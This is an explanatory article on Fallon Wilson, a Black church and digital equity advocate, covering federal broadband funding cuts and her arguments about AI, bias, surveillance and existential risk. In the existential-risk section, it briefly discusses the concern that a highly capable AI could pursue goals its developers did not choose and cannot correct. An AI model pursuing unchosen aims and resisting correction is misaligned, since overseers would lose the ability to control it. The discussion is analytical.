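The subsidy ended on June 1, 2024, less than three weeks before the first Bible study, because Congress had not provided more money. Members of both parties had introduced a bill to extend it. Wilson blamed the delay on the presidential election and said that churches that had signed people up would now have to "unsign 22 million people". Churches had used their credibility to recommend the program, so its end could make the next federal offer harder to promote.

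She then turned to two other funds from the 2021 infrastructure law, BEAD's $42.45 billion and the Digital Equity Act's $2.75 billion. In her 2023 essay for Tech Policy Press, Wilson had called the Act "a watershed moment for state governments" and urged residents to demand fair spending, using her institute's city index as one guide. The Act provided $60 million for states to write plans and $1.44 billion to carry them out, which left about $1.25 billion for competitive grants. In June 2024 she said the coalition would watch how states spent the money and its churches and nonprofits would apply for grants.

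The Act suited churches better than BEAD did, though BEAD was 15 times its size. BEAD paid for building networks, which is a job for internet companies and utilities, while the Act paid for training much like the classes and digital navigators in the coalition's toolkit.

The Act's grants were also the first to end, in May 2025, when President Trump called the program racist and unconstitutional and his administration canceled it. Representative Rob Menendez of New Jersey has since led efforts to restore the funding, according to his office. BEAD continued, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department told states to favor the cheapest bids and withdrew its approval for uses other than building networks. This was a further setback for groups like Wilson's, because some states had planned to spend leftover BEAD money on skills and outreach. Her published comments on that month's Bible study were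 about AI and jobs and did not mention either decision.

Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman appointed by Trump, had already disbanded her former FCC council in January 2025, although versions of it had existed under both parties since 2003. MMTC said this "severed a direct channel" between multicultural communities and the regulator, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *MMTC Offers 'Strong Support' For Congressional Push For 'CEDC Act'*.

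In March 2026 Menendez and three other House Democrats introduced a bill to restore the council with at least 30 members. Branson supported it for MMTC, arguing that a council established by law would not be "subject to elimination by a single administrative decision". Even if the bill passed, the FCC could still ignore the council's advice. The bill was still in committee in late August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Communications Equity and Diversity Council Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

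### Present role

Wilson is probably still MMTC's vice president of policy, but the last firmly dated evidence is from June 18, 2025, when Broadband Breakfast quoted her under that title. MMTC's staff page still listed her in July 2026, but its text is years old and describes a 2020 grant as recent. Network X Americas also lists her with an MMTC title among the speakers for its May 2026 conference, but that profile was already online by June 2025. MMTC's president, Branson, spoke for the organization on the FCC council bill, which is normal for a president and doesn't suggest that Wilson had left.

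She also remains associated with #BlackTechFutures. Her biographies place her on the advisory boards of the Digital Equity Research Center and the Digital Black Religion Project, and on the research advisory council of the Siegel Family Endowment. The endowment's *Siegel Research Advisory Council* dates its list of members to 2023–2024, so her term on the council may have ended. The IIC calls Wilson herself a member of the World Economic Forum's Edison Alliance, which works on digital inclusion, while Network X Americas says the alliance selected her institute. In 2023 she founded Sistas 4 Digital Equity, which supports Black women who lead digital equity work.

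Network X Americas has the fullest list of her awards since 2021:

| Year | Award | Recognized work, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Rising Star in Technology, National Organization of Black Elected Legislative Women | |
| 2021 | Tech Innovadores, Hispanic Technology and Telecommunications Partnership | |
| 2022 | Anthem Award | #BlackTechPolicyWeek |
| 2023 | Anthem Award | The churches' national enrollment day |
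| 2024 | Anthem Award | The institute's reports on four cities |
| 2024 | National Health Equity Award, Balm in Gilead | |

The Anthem Awards are the most independent of these, because the others come from organizations in or close to her field. The Balm in Gilead, for example, was one of the six nonprofits that started the church campaign with MMTC.

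## What she argues about artificial intelligence

Wilson made most of her arguments about AI between 2022 and mid-2024, in interviews and in two essays for Tech Policy Press. The July 2023 essay is mainly about internet access and federal funding. *The Public Interest Technology Field Must Embrace Blackness, Faith & Justice* (Wilson, 2024) gives the fullest account of her position. In it, she argues that AI cannot be fair while many Black people are offline, that understanding justice matters more than understanding technology, and that churches and HBCUs should lead. Her interview with Code for America is undated but most likely from February 2024, since it was for Black History Month and mentions the organization's 2023 summit.

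In June 2025 she spoke about AI and jobs while promoting the churches' second Bible study, but she does not appear to have published a longer argument about AI since 2024. Her views therefore predate current systems, which are far more capable than the chatbots of that time and can work through long tasks on their own.

### No AI future without digital equity

In the April 2024 essay, and again in The Washington Informer a few months later, Wilson said there is no AI future without digital equity and "no digital equity without racial equity". She was partly answering Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said that a few more breakthroughs would bring almost unimaginable abundance. Wilson asked how anyone could build such a world when many Black and brown communities lacked its foundation. She gave Code for America the example of a 70-year-old Black woman with no computer at home,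 and asked how people without a home computer were supposed to learn to spot a deepfake.

Her figures come from several organizations, most of which Black Churches 4 Digital Equity names in its 2024 toolkit. The jobs estimate is from the consulting firm McKinsey, and The Plug cited it in its interview with her.

| Measure | Black Americans | Comparison | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home broadband | 71% of adults | 80% of white adults | Pew Research Center, 2021 |
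| Home computer | 69% of adults | 80% of white adults | Pew Research Center, 2021 |
| Limited or no digital skills | 50% of workers | About a third of all workers | National Skills Coalition, 2020 |
| Broadband available to buy | 74% of residents of the Black Rural South | 96% of all Americans | Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, 2021 |
| Jobs that automation could affect by 2030 | 42% of workers | | McKinsey, 2021 |

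These figures are five or six years old, so they cannot show how large the gaps are now, especially since the federal subsidy ended in 2024. In her 2023 essay, Wilson puts home computers at 65%, probably by mistake, and says that 29% of Black adults have no home internet connection. Pew measured broadband, so some of that 29% had a slower connection or used their phones. The distinction matters for AI because popular chatbots work on a phone. Someone with only a phone can ask a chatbot about a medical bill but would find it much harder to use one for a course or office work.

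McKinsey's estimate covers jobs that automation could affect, and is not a forecast that 42% of Black workers will lose their jobs. McKinsey also made it before ChatGPT came out, and AI can now do far more office and professional work. More recently, the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies (2025) raised a similar concern about jobs in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, warning of disruption in industries that employ a high percentage of Black workers.

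Wilson is right that people who are offline will miss many of AI's benefits, but internet access does little to protect people from AI that others use on them. A bank can use AI to score a loan applicant, and a landlord can use it to screen a tenant, whether or not that person has broadband. Protecting people from these uses takes rules, and Wilson was impatient with the effort to write them. She wrote that an "endless regulation fight" against would-be tech oligarchs exhausts advocates and leads them to overlook the digital divide.

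Other civil rights groups have pursued both aims together. The Leadership Conference (2025), a national coalition, asked Congress for broadband access and AI standards in the same letter. That December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. One response in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order* was that digital equity itself "depends on enforceable, adaptive safeguards". That position is more convincing than Wilson's order of priorities, because a family that gets online in a city without such safeguards is still exposed to the harm they are meant to prevent.

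By 2026 some Black leaders were emphasizing skills more than internet connections. In *If AI Is the New Language of Power*, Sharpton (2026) introduced an AI literacy program from his National Action Network and said he wanted Black communities to be "fluent". BlackPressUSA's op-ed *Closing the Next Digital Divide*, published that November, called for literacy programs and accountability for developers. Wilson's idea of digital equity already included skills, so these campaigns extend her argument more than they contradict it.

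### Justice before technical knowledge

Wilson supports her second claim with three examples from Black history. In 1925 A. Philip Randolph founded the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters to improve the working conditions of Black railway porters, whom white unions excluded. The porters did not need to know how large a firebox a powerful locomotive required. In 1955 Jo Ann Robinson of the Women's Political Council and Edgar Nixon, a porter and union leader, helped launch the Montgomery bus boycott without needing to know how buses worked. Wilson calls these organizers "experts in justice".

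Her third example is Jesse Jackson, who went to Silicon Valley in 2014 and demanded that technology companies publish data on staff diversity. (The essay calls him "Jr.", but that is his son.) Jackson had studied sociology and divinity, and Wilson credits him with making possible ten years of corporate diversity programs.

She had been less impressed in 2020, when she told VentureBeat that companies had released their numbers "and yet ... now you still have no change". Later data mostly support this view. Black workers held 7.4% of high-tech jobs in 2025 but made up 12.7% of the workforce, according to BlackPressUSA's *Can Black Houston Create a Black Tech Corridor?*. Jackson got companies to release their numbers without having any technical knowledge, but this did not lead to equal hiring.

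The comparison with trains and buses also has a limit. Everyone in Montgomery could see the seating rule, which had nothing to do with how the buses worked. An AI system can have an unfair rule built into it, and an applicant it rejects may not know the rule exists.

Organizers can win a great deal without understanding how an AI system works. They can stop a city from buying one, make an employer say when it uses AI, or secure the right to appeal to a person. But they need technical help to specify some remedies and to check whether those remedies work. For example, the AI Civil Rights Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in December 2025, would require independent audits for discrimination, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Organizers could help pass the bill, but someone else would have to carry out the audits.

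Suppose a lender's model approves exactly the applicants who would repay a loan, who make up 80 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants. The model makes no errors about either group, yet it approves Black applicants a quarter less often. Wilson's kind of expertise is useful for judging whether that difference is just, given the history behind the gap in incomes and wealth. But an auditor needs access to the system and some statistics to check whether the model really makes no errors.

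Another difference is how quickly the technology changes. The porters' union won its first contract with the Pullman Company in 1937, 12 years after Randolph founded it. AI companies replace their systems much more often than railways replaced sleeping cars, so a campaign that ignores the technology could win a remedy for a system no longer in use.

Wilson's other statements give technical knowledge more weight than the essay does. In her 2021 post for New America, she wrote that she wanted Black students to learn to "deconstruct algorithms". She told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education in 2022 that she wanted Black communities to understand biased algorithms well enough to join her in the work. In her 2019 TEDx talk, she had urged people to pay attention to Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, computer scientists whose tests gave organizers an issue to work on by showing that commercial face-analysis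 software made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

### A wider definition of public interest technology

The same argument leads Wilson to criticize her own field, public interest technology, whose usual definition mentions only "technology expertise". She has no technical training and asks, "Does this definition make room for me?" She also notes that Black students earned 7% of bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a field that admits people by technical skill will exclude most Black people. She wants the field to value organizing skills and an understanding of social justice as highly as engineering.

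Wilson finds precedents for the field in the work of Ida B. Wells, who collected data on lynchings, and Harriet Tubman, who used the stars to lead people out of slavery. She asked Code for America whether Tubman's work wasn't "technology in the public interest".

She asks foundations, governments and companies to pay for writing a new definition of "public interest technology", rather than offering one herself. A new definition would probably matter most for fellowships, jobs and grants, since a church organizer could then apply for money that now goes to programmers. The risk is that the term would stop meaning anything in particular if all work for justice counted.

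One way to avoid this would be to expect both kinds of expertise from a team but only one from each member. Styles and Hyams (2026) describe such a partnership. Meme Styles founded an organization that uses data to advance equity, and Chris Hyams ran the world's largest hiring platform before becoming a visiting lecturer at Huston-Tillotson University, an HBCU in Texas.

### Churches and HBCUs as translators

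Wilson thinks churches are good at explaining things people cannot see. Every week, preachers use stories and images to talk about hope, grief and pain, and she believes they could explain AI in the same way. Her example is a sermon on Ezekiel's valley of dry bones. God asks the prophet whether the bones can live, and a future preacher might ask whether robots are real and what programming would make them "loving to Black people".

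She also cites history, noting that the porters and the Montgomery organizers worked through Black churches and HBCUs, where Black people could lead without anyone else's permission. She told The Plug that HBCUs have always had to think about justice because their students lived under unjust systems, and called them "the vanguard of this new movement for technology ethics". She concedes that Black churches and HBCUs are "imperfect, complicated, and sticky", and that some of their positions do not suit progressive funders.

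In 2024 Wilson wrote that faith was missing from the debate about AI, which is much less true now. In May 2026 the Pope released *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 42,000-word document that people across the AI community have debated, according to Brookings (2026). Black clergy have also taken up the subject. *Black Faith Leaders and AI* (Lacey, 2026) urged Black faith leaders to learn the technology and help shape it. A month later, *Helping communities navigate the AI revolution* (Boulware, 2026) described leaders asking how churches could help their communities with AI.

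Pastors can use AI without being able to explain, for example, how a bank's model scores a loan. Sojourners' *Black Pastors Discuss the Promises and Perils of AI in Church* cites a 2024 Barna Group survey in which 78% of pastors were comfortable using AI to help with marketing. Atlanta Daily World's *At Hampton, Black Clergy Weigh Faith, AI, and Change* (2026) reports that clergy are trying it for sermon research and administration. The reversed statistics in the coalition's own toolkit show how easily someone trusted to explain AI can pass on a mistake, so churches would need someone to check their material.

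Churches may also be losing some of the trust that makes them useful translators. One in three Americans trust AI as much as a pastor, according to a survey reported in June by Boulware (2026) in *Survey*. The share may be lower among Black churchgoers. But if people start asking chatbots their questions about AI, the chatbots' developers will be doing part of the job that Wilson wants churches to do.

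### Bias, surveillance and "Black joy datasets"

Wilson considers bias in AI a serious problem. She uses the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's term "New Jim Code" for discrimination that programmers build into software, and Word In Black reported that she blames biased AI partly on the lack of diversity in technology companies. But she told The Plug that biased algorithms are "only one part" of what Black people face. She made the same point to Diverse, noting that research universities and mostly white institutions had created many centers on algorithmic bias. Her examples of other problems were telehealth and cashless payment, which can exclude people without internet access even if every algorithm is fair.

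She also objects to surveillance. She told Code for America that a Black tech future would not include police robot dogs or any technology that "surveils and targets us". Removing bias would not resolve this objection. Facial recognition that worked equally well on everyone would be fairer in one sense, but it would also let the police track Black residents more reliably.

Wilson has proposed "Black joy datasets", which she described to The Plug as a way to train machines to see Black people as more than "deficits". AI systems learn patterns from their training data, so if the data about Black people mostly covers arrests, debt and low test scores, a system will tend to associate Black people with those things. A Black joy dataset would presumably add material on Black family life, art, worship and invention. Wilson has not said what it would contain, who would own it or how people would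 consent to appear in it.

The idea makes most sense for systems that produce text and images, since these can repeat the portrayals of Black life in their data. It would do little for a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, because family photographs and festival recordings would not change the lending records it learns from. When leaders of Facebook's AI research described bias as a lack of balanced data in 2020, Gebru replied that the problem went much deeper. A large archive of Black life could also aid the surveillance that Wilson opposes, unless its owners controlled who could use it.

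### Existential risk and foundation money

Wilson's comments on catastrophic risk from AI are short and dismissive. In the April 2024 essay she referred to "the fear-mongering comments of tech leaders about existential risk" (the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). She also put the word "threat" in quotation marks when she compared AI's future dangers with present needs. Around the same time, the notes for the podcast episode *Building Black Tech Futures with Dr. Fallon Wilson* described her as "sick and tired of the conversation around Artificial Intelligence".

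Wilson has some reason for suspicion, because talk of all-powerful AI can promote a company's product and draw attention away from the people AI already harms. But she questions people's motives when she calls this "fear-mongering", and she gives no argument that the danger is unreal. Scientists with no AI product to sell have also warned about it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. An AI catastrophe would harm Black communities too, whether or not they had broadband.

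The best reply starts from Wilson's own hopes. She told Code for America that she wants a world where "AI loved Black people", and that machines are "no worse than the people who program them". The second statement is too optimistic, because developers do not write a modern AI system's values line by line. They train it on enormous amounts of data and reward the behavior they want, and the result can behave in ways none of them intended. People who worry about catastrophe fear that a very capable system could pursue aims its developers did not choose and could not correct. If developers cannot reliably make AI care about people at all, they cannot make it love Black people either. What Wilson wants most therefore depends on some of the research she would put second.

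Chow (2025), in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, reported that Christian leaders were pressing lawmakers to limit AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, runs a project with traditional religions. Its team brought together computer scientists and leaders of several faiths in June 2026, according to Vish and Khan (2026), in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*. Wilson's church coalition could be a useful ally for such groups because it has lobbied Congress and reaches people who rarely attend AI conferences.

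Her complaint about foundations is more specific and more persuasive. She objected that they had created many funds to address AI's threats and opportunities but offered little help with state and city digital equity plans. Federal broadband money often came with conditions that small organizations could not meet, such as raising matching funds, getting a bank's letter of credit, or spending first and claiming the money back. A church that wins a $100,000 grant paid as reimbursement has to find $100,000 before it can begin. A foundation could lend the church that money and, once repaid, lend it to another church.

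Work on catastrophic risk and work on broadband compete for money within a foundation that has a fixed budget. The competition is probably weaker across philanthropy, because many donors who fund work on catastrophic risk chose that cause specifically and would not otherwise pay for broadband. Wilson names no fund and gives no totals, so it is unclear how much money, if any, moved from one cause to the other. Interest in AI can also help groups like hers. The Siegel Family Endowment cited AI's effect on society as a reason when it announced more than $16.3 million in grants, and her institute was among the recipients.

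Digital equity lost the most funding when the government's internet subsidy and Digital Equity Act grants ended. Foundations would have struggled to replace that money even if they had stopped funding AI work altogether.
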